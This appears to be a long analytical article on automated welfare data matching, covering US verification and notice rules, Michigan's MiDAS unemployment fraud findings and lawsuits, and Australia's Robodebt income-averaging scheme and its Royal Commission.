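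This narrow exception would not cover the $9,000 bank balance, because the balance is not a benefit that the source agency pays. No board could waive verification of it, however reliable the bank's records were. If the hit had instead come from the department that pays veterans' pensions and shown that the man was drawing one of $400 a month, a board could have allowed the agency to accept that figure without independent verification.

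Congress told the budget office to explain how boards should decide, and the office published its proposal in April 1991. It would have allowed waivers only for data the office called unambiguous, such as a cost-of-living increase or a Department of Defense list of the names, ranks and status of reservists who had been on duty. The second example is hard to reconcile with the statute, since military status is not an amount of benefits paid. The office seems to have wanted to preserve the exchange that agencies had been worried about.

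To support a high degree of confidence, the proposal suggested that program staff show the board how both agencies collect and maintain their data, and how reliable each system's managers think the data are. Staff could add audit results, risk assessments, known weaknesses in financial controls, and information about the security of the systems and the staff who use them. The recipient agency could supply its past error rates, and the source agency could explain how quickly its data go out of date. Not every item would be necessary, and the office did not require a thorough audit. A board would have to review the evidence again whenever the agencies renewed their agreement, and reconsider its waiver if a database change affected data quality.

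The proposal has no minimum accuracy rate, and nearly all the evidence on its list concerns whole systems. A board could be right to trust a file that is 99 percent accurate, but if the file covers a million people, 10,000 of them have a wrong entry. Once the board waives verification, only the notice protects those people.

The office asked for comments by May 23, 1991, but never issued a final version, so for three decades the proposal was the only official account of how much confidence is enough. Ortiz found in 2022 that the office still linked to the proposal on its page of privacy guidance, which suggests that agencies were meant to follow it.

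The House committee gave the main reply to the complaint about cost when it reported the 1990 changes. It accepted a shortcut for one class of data but insisted that nobody should lose a benefit because of an unverified match. Some arithmetic supports this. Suppose an agency matches 100 people who each receive $900 a month, and 38 of the matches are correct, roughly the rate at which HMRC confirmed its matches. If the agency keeps paying everyone for another month while it checks, it pays $34,200 that it did not owe. If it cuts everyone off at once, it withholds $55,800 that month from people who are entitled to it.

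By the same calculation, the wait looks less valuable once an agency has verified well. If verification raises the share of correct hits to 95 in 100, a further month's wait costs $85,500 in overpayments and protects $4,500 in rightful benefits. Waiting can still be justified because the agency can try to recover an overpayment, while a person with $300 in the bank may not manage a month without income. But the case for waiting is weaker than the case for verification. Congress more or less followed this logic in 1990, when it loosened the waiting period for any program with its own rules and kept verification for all but the simplest data.

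### How agencies carry out the duties

The Social Security Administration's *Interface Operations and Related Issues* (1997), part of the agency's staff manual, applies these rules to SSI. The agency last revised it in 2007 and still had it online in October 2026. It instructs staff to verify all data from a computer match independently and to give advance notice before any adverse action. It exempts comparisons with the agency's own files of benefits and earnings, in line with the Act's exception for matches inside one agency. Field offices must treat match alerts as their most urgent work on people already receiving SSI. If someone's payments have already stopped for another reason, staff don't act on the match result until payments are about to resume.

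Verification also allows staff to reopen decisions up to two years old, because the manual treats verified match data as new evidence. The date of the computer run counts as the date the agency questioned the old decision, so a slow check doesn't necessarily shorten the period for which a recipient may owe money.

The standard letters show the steps the agency intended for a hit like the $9,000. It first writes to the man to make an appointment, names the source of the data, states the amount and period, and asks him to bring any records he has. After the interview, it checks the information with whoever holds the original record. If it then decides that it overpaid him, its letter must name that source (the agency's sample entry is "XYZ Bank").

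Here the agency writes to the recipient before it verifies anything. This is sensible because he can quickly explain what the bank can't. But it blurs the legal steps, because the agency counts the 30 days from the appointment letter, when it has no findings beyond the match itself. A later SSI letter makes up for this by announcing the planned cut and giving him another 30 days to appeal and keep his check.

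Where the board has waived verification, staff rarely need to handle the case. The manual lists matches with the Department of Veterans Affairs, the Railroad Retirement Board and the Office of Personnel Management, which pays federal pensions. For these matches, the computer system posts the new figure, produces the notice and adjusts the benefit automatically, unless the data need further work.

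The automated system has not always observed this wait. In its 1994 instructions, the agency acknowledged that in some cases its system was "not capable of waiting 30 days" before it used a match to reduce a payment. Local staff had to work out afterwards whether the person was owed another check. In other cases, the agency had promised to wait but found within the 30 days that it owed the recipient extra money for a different reason, and it used the unconfirmed figure to reduce that sum. The recipient then received less because of information the agency had said it would not use yet, although the agency could argue that nobody's regular check went down.

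Waiting to use match data can also hurt the recipient. When someone's income had fallen enough for SSI payments to start again, the agency used the data immediately so that the person didn't have to wait a month for the first check. The person had 60 days to appeal.

State agencies have similar duties when they use the National Directory of New Hires, a federal file of employers' reports of new hires and quarterly wages. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) supplies these data to food-assistance agencies, and federal law requires every state to take part. For unemployment insurance, the state sends HHS the name and Social Security number of each applicant and recipient, and gets back reports of new jobs and wages.

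Ortiz quotes a condition from an earlier version of the unemployment agreement. The state acknowledges that the directory is "not conclusive evidence" of a person's address and employment, and promises to verify the information independently before it denies, reduces or ends benefits. A new-hire report doesn't include what the person earned in a given week, so the state has to ask the employer or the claimant.

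The U.S. Department of Labor advised in 1989 that the Matching Act doesn't apply when a state compares its unemployment claims with its own wage records, because those are not federal records. A claimant could therefore have a right under the Act to verification of a job if the state found it in the national directory, but not if it found the same job in its own files.

### When silence counts as confirmation

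Verification takes staff time, and a letter costs little. An agency may therefore be tempted to send the person the match, ask whether it is correct, and treat no reply as confirmation. It can then claim that one letter met its duties to give notice, wait and verify.

The Matching Act doesn't permit an agency to treat a recipient's silence as verification. The end of the response period satisfies only the duty to wait. Verification is a separate condition, and Congress described it as the agency investigating and confirming the information.

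The Social Security Administration's standard letters come close to violating the verification requirement. In its letters about veterans', railroad and federal pensions, the agency tells recipients that if they don't make contact within 30 days, "we will assume the information is correct". This is lawful if the board has properly waived verification for those data, because the agency is then relying on the board's confidence in the file rather than on the recipient's silence. Some of the letters are still troubling. In one version, the agency says it isn't changing the person's payment at the moment but will assume the new figure is right and may use it later. People told that their payment isn't changing have little reason to call, and a year later the figure may cost them money.

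If the man ignores an appointment letter about other data, such as bank accounts or unemployment benefits, the agency writes again to say it will stop his payments because he has not provided the information it asked for. He can still appeal within 30 days and keep his check. The manual requires staff to follow separate instructions before they suspend anyone's payments for not answering.

This argument has some merit, because only he and his mother know why his name is on the account, and SSI recipients must report changes in their circumstances. If people could block an inquiry by not opening their mail, the agency could never resolve cases that depend on evidence they hold. The agency can also argue that it is stopping his payments because he failed to cooperate, not because of the match. But it would never have written to him without the match, and the Act covers any suspension "as a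 result of" the information a match produces. The agency could at least have asked the bank for the balance and the date his mother added his name, since neither requires his help.

The reason the agency records for the cut matters later. If it suspends the recipient for not responding, he can bring in his bank statements, show that he was eligible all along and have his payments restored. If it records as a fact that he owned $9,000, it can also bill him for the months when he supposedly had too much. His failure to respond may be a fair reason to suspend payments and ask again, but it's a poor basis for claiming that he owes money.

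How strongly a failure to reply suggests that a hit is right depends on who fails to reply. Suppose an agency writes to 100 people and half of the hits are wrong. Of the 50 people whose hits are right, 40 don't reply, perhaps because they have no defense. Of the 50 whose hits are wrong, 20 don't reply. The 60 people who don't reply then include 20, or one in three, who did nothing wrong.

In general, the odds that an unanswered hit is right equal the odds before the letter multiplied by a ratio. The ratio is the share of correctly matched people who stay silent divided by the share of wrongly matched people who do. In the example it is 80 percent over 40 percent, so even odds become two to one. If both groups are equally likely to stay silent, the ratio is one and the agency learns nothing from silence.

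People fail to answer for many reasons other than guilt. They may have moved, be in the hospital, not read English well, or be unable to tell from a vague letter what the agency is asking. Anthony Nel was a citizen and had the papers to prove it, but he missed the deadline on his letter from Texas. In a disability benefit program, a large share of the people wrongly matched may not manage to reply. If 35 of the 50 wrongly matched people in the example don't reply, instead of 20, almost half of the unanswered hits are wrong.

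An agency could measure this by fully investigating a random sample of the hits that nobody answered. Without such a sample, it can't distinguish people who had no defense from people who never opened the letter. Michigan's unemployment agency and Australia's welfare department both later turned unanswered inquiries into debts on a very large scale.

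## MiDAS: automated fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to administer unemployment benefits in October 2013. For the first 22 months, the agency also had it issue fraud findings, many of them against people who had simply not answered a questionnaire. The agency later reversed about 44,000 of the fraud findings from that period.

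MiDAS contained no learned model, although journalists have called it faulty AI. The agency supplied fixed rules, known as logic trees, and a contractor programmed them. In *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* (December 2020), Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". His account is more reliable than the better-known one in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, because he wrote after the two sides had exchanged evidence, while the appeals judges were summarizing the plaintiffs' complaint. Parts of the complaint were too sweeping. For example, it alleged that no human took part in any fraud finding, but the case files showed that staff had opened several of the plaintiffs' cases.

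### From a wage record to a garnished paycheck

According to the complaint, the agency compared its claim files with records from employers, other state agencies and the federal government. It went back as far as six years, so many of the people it checked no longer had any dealings with it. The system flagged a case when two records conflicted, for example when an employer had reported wages for a person who was claiming benefits, or had protested that the person had quit.

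Wages caused particular trouble because the agency paid benefits by the week, while employers often reported wages by the quarter. When the agency had no weekly figures, it could divide the quarterly total evenly among the weeks, a practice known as income spreading. Australia's Robodebt program did much the same. Khadija Cole received benefits from March to June 2014, and the agency later found that she had also earned exactly $733.45 in every week between April 5 and June 28. Few people who move in and out of work earn the same amount every week, and Cole offered the figure as evidence of averaging.

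After a flag, MiDAS generated a questionnaire, the only step that staff could not do by hand. In the version quoted in the complaint, the agency asked whether the person had intentionally given false information to get benefits. It also asked why the person had felt entitled to them, and the listed answers included needing the money, reporting take-home pay instead of gross pay, and not understanding how to report earnings. The form gave no facts about the accusation, although the agency's older forms did. People could add a statement and evidence, but someone who didn't know which job or week was in question could hardly know what to send.

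Some of the listed answers led automatically to a finding of intentional fraud, even if the person also denied giving false information on purpose. One of these answers was apparently that the person had needed the money, which is true of most people who claim unemployment benefits. The program had no way to assess intent. State auditors criticized this in April 2016, according to a plaintiffs' lawyer in InsuranceNewsNet's *Ruling awaited on class-action suit against UI Agency*.

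People who had chosen paper mail had 14 days to return the questionnaire, while those who had "gone green" had 10. The agency posted the questionnaire to the online accounts of people who had gone green and sent them a generic email telling them to check it. Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff, had stopped claiming in June 2013 and got her questionnaire in May 2014. She admitted that she sometimes deleted the agency's emails and didn't read the letters in her account, because she was no longer seeking benefits. Michelle Davison had chosen paper mail and had probably moved by the time her questionnaire arrived. The post office returned a later notice as undeliverable. She gave the agency her new address in December 2014, but it never sent the questionnaire again.

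If a person didn't reply in time, the rules required a finding that they had knowingly misled the agency. The new form didn't mention this consequence, although a consultant had advised the agency to make clear that answering was mandatory. If the message went to an account the person had stopped using a year earlier, their silence is almost no evidence that they meant to deceive.

The agency then sent two notices with the same title and form number. In one, it explained why it thought it had overpaid the person. In the other, it accused the person of intentional misrepresentation without explaining why it thought so. It followed these with a list of overpayments and a penalty, which was twice the total if the total was under $500 and four times the total otherwise. For the 13 weeks in Cole's case, the agency demanded $362 a week, or $4,706, plus a penalty of $18,824.

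The person had 30 days to appeal, and the agency didn't mention that it could accept a late appeal for good cause. After that, MiDAS issued a demand for the debt, the penalty and interest. If the person didn't pay, it sent requests to the federal and state tax authorities to intercept any refund, and if that wasn't enough, the agency garnished wages. The agency collected $5,983.71 this way from Kristen Mendyk, whose questionnaires and notices had gone to her old address.

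### Fixed rules and the people who chose them

Once a case was open, the process required almost no human judgment. The system's log marked each automatic change as "batch". In Mendyk's cases, batch changes moved the file from awaiting a decision to closed within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. An agency witness nevertheless testified that an examiner had made the findings.

Human review might not have changed much. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan found that staff who decided cases themselves applied the same logic trees, so an unanswered questionnaire still led to a fraud finding. Hyon Pak's case shows how little a person's involvement could add. Pak answered three questionnaires in September 2012 but ignored two more that came in October, thinking they were duplicates. More than two years later, an employee typed the old answers into MiDAS and opened the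 fraud cases. MiDAS closed the cases about four hours later, and that day the agency issued four fraud findings, which it eventually reversed.

FAST Enterprises helped create MiDAS by adapting its commercial software for Michigan. CSG Government Solutions, a consultancy, helped write the request for bids, which required software that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention". CSG's other advice was mixed. It recommended that an examiner review the system's proposed decisions and that the agency tell people how much money was at stake, but the agency did neither. CSG also recommended spreading wages when an employer didn't respond and the claimant gave no credible figures, and it urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because the penalties seemed too harsh.

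Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy group, testified to having recommended against the fraud rules and being ignored. Lawson recounts this in a 2021 ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. Sharon Moffett-Massey, who became the agency's director in April 2014, said that in August 2015 she ordered staff to turn off the automatic fraud findings because employees had warned her that the system was finding fraud too often.

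Developers may struggle to explain why a learned model gave one person a high score. Nobody involved in MiDAS had that excuse, because the rule that silence meant deliberate fraud was explicit, and anyone with the logic trees could have questioned it before the first letter went out.

### What the error rates measure

The earliest official evidence came from appeals. According to The Hill's *Levin demands review of alleged fraud in Michigan's jobless benefits program*, a February 2016 audit by Michigan's auditor general found that judges had affirmed only 8 percent of the computer's fraud findings on appeal and had reversed or dismissed 64 percent. These figures covered only appealed findings, so they couldn't establish how many findings were wrong overall. Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, pressed for a review of every case. WDET's *Feds say Michigan Must Reopen Unemployment Fraud Cases*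 (2016) reported that the federal government could withhold $100 million if the state refused to re-examine them.

The well-known 93 percent figure dates from December 2016, when the agency had reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the computer had made alone and reversed 20,965 of them, the Associated Press (2017) reported. Those findings were only some of the cases that MiDAS had flagged as fraud, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) put at 53,633.

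In 2017 the agency turned to cases that staff had also handled. By May it had reviewed 14,454 of them and reversed 47.5 percent (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). The final count covers 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed. The agency reversed 85 percent of the computer-only findings and 44 percent of those that an investigator had also handled, for a total of about 44,000 reversals, or 70 percent (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017).

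People often mix up the totals. All of those below concern fraud cases from the period between October 2013 and August 2015.

| Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 20,965 | Computer-only findings that the agency had reversed by December 2016, out of 22,427 reviewed | Associated Press |
| About 40,000 | People involved in roughly 50,000 cases, by the agency's estimate in early 2017 | Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency |
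| 40,195 | Computer-only findings in the final review, which is a count of cases and not of people | Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency |
| 22,589 | Findings in the final review that the computer started and an investigator then handled | Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency |
| 49,910 | People with a fraud case in the period, by the agency's final count | Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency |
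| 53,633 | Cases that MiDAS had flagged as fraud, by the count of December 2016 | Michigan Public |

The 93 percent therefore applies only to the first 22,427 computer-made findings. If those are all among the 40,195, the agency reversed about 74 percent of the rest. It didn't explain the drop. *Automated Stategraft*, a 2024 account by the law professor Kohl, applies the 93 percent to more than 60,000 findings, which would mean about 58,000 reversals instead of 44,000. In 2019 the appeals judges mistakenly credited the review to the auditor general, but the agency FOX 17 (2016) quoted at the time had done it itself.

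A person whose fraud finding was reversed could still owe money. The agency said that in most reversed cases people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to commit fraud. Mendyk conceded that she had reported her wages incorrectly but said it was a mistake. MiDAS's precision in detecting fraud was about 7 percent in the first batch. Its precision in detecting overpayments was presumably much higher, but the agency has not published a figure.

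By May 2017, 72 percent of the reversals in staff-handled cases involved claims for which the agency had averaged quarterly wages. The agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which employers were often reluctant to do. Some of these people may have worked in the weeks they claimed, but the agency had accused them of fraud without evidence that they had, and it was right to reverse the findings.

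Fraud findings that staff had handled were wrong less often than those made by computer alone, but this doesn't show how much the staff helped, because investigators may have seen the cases with more evidence. The 44 percent error rate in staff-handled cases is still terrible for a finding that could quintuple a debt.

By December 2016 the agency had repaid $5.4 million to 2,571 people, about one person for every eight fraud findings it had reversed. In many of those cases it had never collected any money. By August 2017 it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

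### The duties that Michigan broke

States run unemployment insurance, but the federal government pays their administrative costs on certain conditions. Under section 303 of the Social Security Act, a state must use methods that ensure full payment of benefits when due, and must give a fair hearing to anyone whose claim it denies. In October 2015, the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 1-16* explained what these conditions require when a computer match suggests an overpayment.

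Section 1137 of the same Act contains the income-checking system that Congress ordered in 1984. It requires people to give their Social Security number to qualify for benefits (U.S. Department of Labor, 2022), and a state can use that number to match records. Its verification clause is aimed at tax information that comes through the Treasury, so it would have covered any MiDAS flag based on such information. It doesn't obviously cover a discrepancy in an employer's own report. The department didn't rely on section 1137 in its letter.

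The Matching Act also left a gap, because it did not cover matches with a state's own wage records. It did apply when Michigan used the federal directory of new hires, because the Department of Health and Human Services makes compliance a condition of access. The Labor Department closed the wage-record gap by telling states to verify every hit independently, whether or not the Act covers it.

Measured against the department's letter and its later supplement, the U.S. Department of Labor's *Federal Requirements to Protect Claimant Rights*, MiDAS failed at nearly every step:

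- **Spreading quarterly wages** broke the duty to verify. A state must try to get weekly figures from both the employer and the claimant, and it can't establish an overpayment from a quarterly total alone. It may spread wages over a pay period of up to a month if neither provides weekly figures, but it must then let the claimant rebut the result. Checking the hit against another database doesn't count as verification.
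- **The questionnaire** broke the duty to tell people about the conflicting information and let them answer it.
- **The delivery** of forms to old addresses and dormant accounts, with no follow-up, broke the duty to make reasonable attempts to reach people. The department expects a state to check its contact details and to try email or telephone if it has them.
- **The default finding** broke the duty to investigate. A state may stop current payments if someone ignores a proper request for information, but the failure to reply doesn't establish that earlier payments were wrong. Fraud also depends on credibility and intent, so an employee has to decide it.
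- **The fraud notice** broke the duty to give the facts and reasons behind a decision.

The seizures are a less obvious breach, because the department allows a state to start recovering money once it has issued a valid decision, even before an appeal is over. Michigan's decisions were not valid, so the agency had no proper basis for taking refunds and wages.

The department lets a state issue an overpayment decision without staff involvement if the claimant has had a proper chance to respond but hasn't, and if the employer has supplied enough information to establish the amount for each week. It does not allow this for fraud decisions.

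Moffett-Massey argued in September 2015 that nothing in the federal rules limited automatic decisions. Michigan had already turned off the feature that made them, and the department issued its letter a few weeks later. She may have been right that the earlier rules didn't mention automation, but the department presented its letter as a reminder of existing law, and the duty to hear from people never depended on who or what made the decision. Michigan's statute also required the agency to designate "representatives" to examine claims and determine the facts, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan held that a computer program is clearly not a representative.

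### The lawsuits and the settlement

The first major case to end was *Zynda v. Arwood*, a federal suit by several claimants and the Sugar Law Center, a Detroit legal organization. In the settlement, the state agreed to suspend collections under the automated system and review the system's findings. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), the state also promised to send fraud decisions by mail as well as email, obtain wage records it could assign to particular weeks, and hold off collection during an appeal. Michigan's legislature separately banned fraud findings based solely on computer-identified discrepancies and cut the maximum penalty from four times the overpayment to the amount of the overpayment.

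In *Cahoo*, five claimants sought damages from agency officials and the contractors. The officials claimed qualified immunity, which protects them unless they violated a clearly established right. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit let the due process claim continue, holding that any reasonable official would have known that people must have notice and a hearing before losing their property. The court wrote that "MiDAS did not create itself" in rejecting the officials' attempt to blame the software.

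The claim was less successful once there was evidence. Lawson refused to let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone affected, and dismissed Pak's claim. In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a majority at the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit then granted immunity to Moffett-Massey and Geskey, the last two officials in the case. None of the four remaining plaintiffs had been receiving benefits when the agency accused them. They lost money months or years later, after the agency had issued notices and offered an appeal, and the majority found no earlier case that clearly made this unlawful. The majority didn't decide whether the forms violated the Constitution. The claims against FAST and CSG were still pending then.

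The reasoning is defensible as a matter of immunity, but it gives a lot of weight to an appeal that many people didn't know they had. It also means that people the agency accused years after their claims ended, who were least likely to see a notice, had the weaker constitutional case.

Claimants did better in the state courts. *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, a class action filed in 2015, reached the Michigan Supreme Court twice. In April 2019 the court held that the deadline for suing ran from when the agency first seized a person's money. The ruling let the case proceed, but only for people from whom the agency had first collected on or after March 9, 2015. Of the three named plaintiffs, Grant Bauserman and Teddy Broe had filed in time and Karl Williams had not, according to the Michigan Court of Appeals in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency*.

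In the second ruling, *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that people can sue the state for damages when it violates their rights under Michigan's constitution, unless the constitution leaves enforcement of the right to another branch of government or another branch has already provided an adequate remedy.

Three months later, the state agreed to pay $20 million. The Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action* presents this as fair compensation for people the government had falsely accused. The Court of Claims gave final approval in January 2024. About 3,000 people were to share the money, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. An equal split would give each person about $6,700 before legal fees, but the actual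 awards depended on each person's losses and hardship.

The Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Court Approval* (2023) gives the conditions for a share of the settlement. The fraud finding had to come from the automatic process between October 2013 and August 2015, and the agency had to have first collected money on or after March 9, 2015. This excluded anyone whose money the agency began taking earlier, even if it continued after that date. The agency began seizing Mendyk's money in May 2014, so she would have missed the cutoff by ten months. The conditions also excluded people whose findings came from staff and people from whom the agency never collected, even if the accusation had harmed them in other ways.

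Some disputes about old findings continued after the agency's 2017 review. Kohl reported in 2024 that the agency still treated a fraud finding as final if the person had missed the 30-day deadline, and that some people it had wrongly accused were still losing wages to pay the penalties. By then Michigan had hired the consultancy Deloitte to replace MiDAS at an estimated cost of $78 million, and the agency's director aimed to have the new system working by 2025.

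## Robodebt: averaged income and automated debts in Australia

From 2015 to 2019, under a scheme known as Robodebt, Australia's Department of Human Services averaged people's annual pay over 26 fortnights and demanded back any benefits they would not have been due on that income. Michigan's agency had done much the same with quarterly wages. Justice Beach (2026) approved compensation for Robodebt's victims in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* and put the unlawful debts at no less than A$1.763 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected roughly A$751 million from about 381,000 of them.

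Robodebt did not use a learned model either. Its central calculation was a division by 26, which staff applied by hand in the first year.

### The process before and after 2015

Australian benefits for unemployed people and students depend on what the person earns each fortnight, so recipients report their earnings that often. The Australian Taxation Office holds employers' figures for the whole year. The department had compared the two since 2004 and found about 300,000 discrepancies a year. A yearly total doesn't show when the money came in, so a discrepancy was only a reason to review someone's file.

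*Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated complaints about the scheme, describes the old process. Staff ranked the discrepancies by risk and looked into about 20,000 a year. A compliance officer asked the person for payslips. If these didn't settle the matter, the officer used a legal power to get payroll records from the employer, and entered the pay for each fortnight into a debt calculator. Staff could average the yearly figure only after trying "every possible means" of finding the actual fortnightly amounts.

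This was slow, and it left about 280,000 discrepancies a year unexamined. The department had stored them since the 2010–11 financial year, and in early 2015 it proposed to review them all. It planned about 783,000 reviews for 2016–17, about 39 times the old number. Much of the saving came from no longer asking employers for information. Instead, the computer would send letters to recipients, who would enter their own earnings on a website, and it would fill any gaps with the average.

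Robodebt reversed the burden of proof. Previously, before claiming money back, staff had to find out what someone earned in a fortnight, or at least try every way of finding out. Under Robodebt, the department assumed a figure, and the person owed the money unless she could disprove it. Unlike the department, she had no power to demand an employer's records.

The department began in July 2015 with an interim version, in which staff worked through 100,000 discrepancies using the method the software later automated. People who replied at least spoke to a compliance officer who could listen and enter their figures. The fully automated version followed in September 2016.

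### One woman's debt

Glenn describes the case of a woman he calls Ms H. She stopped working for a company, "business M", in November 2010, moved away and claimed Newstart Allowance, the unemployment benefit at the time. She told Centrelink, the department's benefits service, that she had left the job.

Her case began with data matching. CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal* explains that the tax office looked for the department's recipients in its own payroll and tax data, checked their identities and returned the matched records. The department then compared incomes. Ms H's tax record showed her working for business M throughout the 2010–11 financial year (July to June).

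On September 30, 2016, Centrelink wrote to Ms H about a discrepancy between her reported earnings and her tax records. People had 21 days to respond to these early letters. The department asked them to "confirm" their income but did not explain averaging or give its compliance helpline number. Ms H did not reply. The system spread her pay from business M across the whole year, including the months when she was unemployed, and Centrelink sent her a debt notice for $5,874.53.

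The online form might not have helped her. Mr S, a casual security guard, confirmed his yearly income online because the figure was correct. His confirmation led the system to average that income, and the department billed him $3,777.43, which it later reduced to zero. Ms D had payslips and a diary of her hours but couldn't work out how to enter her pay for each fortnight. Her debt eventually fell from $2,203.24 to $332.21.

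In November Ms H asked for a reassessment and uploaded bank statements and her employment contract. She tried to get payslips, but business M had changed hands several times. A compliance officer wrongly decided that she had worked there all year. The next day, Centrelink wrote to tell her that the review was complete and she didn't need to do anything. Eight days after that, a debt collector demanded immediate payment of the full amount. She asked staff whether Centrelink could contact the company, and they told her that was her responsibility. A manual reassessment cut the debt to zero in January 2017.

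Centrelink had contacted business M on December 6, 2010, and confirmed that she had left on November 26. This was the decisive fact, and the record was still on her file six years later.

Under Robodebt, the department sent letters asking people about jobs they had held up to six years earlier. The tax office tells people with simple affairs to keep their records for two years, and the department's website had advised keeping employment records for only six months. As in Michigan, many people who didn't respond had never seen the request. Ms B was overseas, and her letters went to her parents' address. Ms G received her debt notice a few days before she gave birth, and by the time she could deal with it five weeks later, the department had sent the debt to collectors.

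The department automatically added a 10 percent recovery fee to the debts of people who didn't respond, although the law exempted anyone with a reasonable excuse. It could also take money from their current benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts.

### How averaging creates a debt

A simplified example with invented numbers shows the error. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and earns nothing for the other 13. She claims a benefit of $500 a fortnight only in the second half of the year. The first $100 of fortnightly income does not affect the benefit (the free area), and each dollar above that reduces it by 50 cents (the taper).

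She earned $26,000 over the year, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. If she had really earned $1,000 in a fortnight, her benefit would have fallen by half of $900, or $450.

| Fortnights | Real income | Averaged income | Benefit paid | Benefit due on averaged income | Debt per fortnight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–13 | $2,000 | $1,000 | None claimed | None claimed | None |
| 14–26 | $0 | $1,000 | $500 | $50 | $450 |

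The department would demand $450 for each of 13 fortnights, or $5,850. Her true debt is zero.

Suppose another woman was out of work for the first half of the year and earned the same $26,000 in the second, while drawing the benefit and reporting no income. At $2,000 a fortnight she was entitled to nothing, so she owes all 13 payments, or $6,500. Averaging produces the same $5,850 debt for her as for the woman who reported honestly, so it undercharges the one who hid her income. Glenn also noted that averaging worked in some people's favor.

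The Matching Act includes a requirement to confirm when a person had the income, which the department did not check. In the first woman's case, the $26,000 is correct and it was hers to spend. An official who checked only those two points would find nothing wrong, because she differs from the woman who owes $6,500 only in the dates of her income.

Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but few recipients did. Peter Whiteford analyzed official data for the Royal Commission into the scheme and reported in Austaxpolicy that, among recipients with earnings, the share whose income was stable over a financial year ranged from under 3 percent of those on youth payments to 5 to 10 percent of those on parenting payments. Of those with unstable incomes, more than 80 percent had periods when their pay differed from their average by over $200 a fortnight. Governments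 had spent decades encouraging recipients to take casual and part-time work, so the department had good reason to expect their earnings to vary.

### How officials defended the scheme

Officials and ministers started from the reasonable premise that recipients must report their earnings, that some don't, and that a government may recover what it overpaid. Glenn accepted this. He thought it entirely reasonable to ask people to explain a discrepancy, and he rejected the popular claim that the system had a 20 percent error rate. The 20 percent was the share of people who got a letter, gave an explanation and ended up with no debt. That share had been similar under the manual process, rising from about 17 percent in 2007–08 to 25.5 percent in 2009–10.

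He was right that a letter of inquiry isn't a false debt. But the 20 percent figure doesn't show that the other 80 percent owed the money, because people who never replied could be assigned a debt by default. The comparison with the old process is also weaker than it looks, because staff then sought payroll records before claiming a debt.

The department's 2015 pilot has the same problem. About 70 percent of its reviews produced a debt, and the average debt was $2,546. But only 40 percent of the people contacted the department after the first letter, and half of those went ahead with the tax office's figures. The department therefore apparently had only the tax office's figures for roughly four people in five. The department listed the low number of appeals among the pilot's results, but reviewers had finished only eight appeals by then and had changed or overturned the decision in seven,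 mostly because of slight miscalculations.

Glenn also concluded that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available to DHS at the time". This is close to circular, because the department had decided to stop collecting the information that would have shown otherwise. He did see some of the danger, and asked whether officials had estimated how many debts were too high or too low. They hadn't. He also listed five people whose debts fell from a total of $16,211 to $1,210 after reassessment. People who complain to an ombudsman are not a random sample, and three of the five did owe something, but the total still fell by more than 90%.

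Pro Bono Australia (2017) reported that Linda Burney, the opposition's human services spokesperson, quoted the minister as insisting in early 2017 that "the system is working well". The government had expected the wider package of welfare measures to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this scheme. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reported that the scheme had cost more than $2.4 billion by June 2026.

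### The warnings and the Royal Commission

After a change of government in 2022, Australia set up a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence. Its head, the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 that averaging did not comply with the *Social Security Act 1991*, which bases the benefit on income in each fortnight. She also found that averaging often gave wrong results and caused suffering. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes her description of the scheme as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

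Officials knew about the legal problem before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which is responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. Policy staff warned that debts calculated this way might be wrong. In February 2015 the minister, Scott Morrison, signed a document recording that the proposal would need new legislation.

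Within two weeks the warning had disappeared. The proposal that went to Cabinet didn't mention averaging, and stated that no legislation was necessary and that the new approach "will not change how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". Holmes found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he never asked why the legal advice seemed to have changed. Morrison testified that officials had told him averaging was an established practice when people didn't respond and there was no other evidence. Holmes rejected this as untrue. The department had used averaging before, but only as a last resort after staff had tried to get information from the employer.

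Public criticism grew in late 2016, and the department paused the scheme in January 2017 to make improvements. Glenn, who was investigating at the time, asked for legal advice on averaging. The Department of Social Services sent him the 2014 advice and new advice that supported the scheme. The Royal Commission found that the new advice was incorrect and that officials had falsely told the Ombudsman that the 2014 advice concerned a different proposal. In April Glenn reported that the scheme complied with the law, and it continued.

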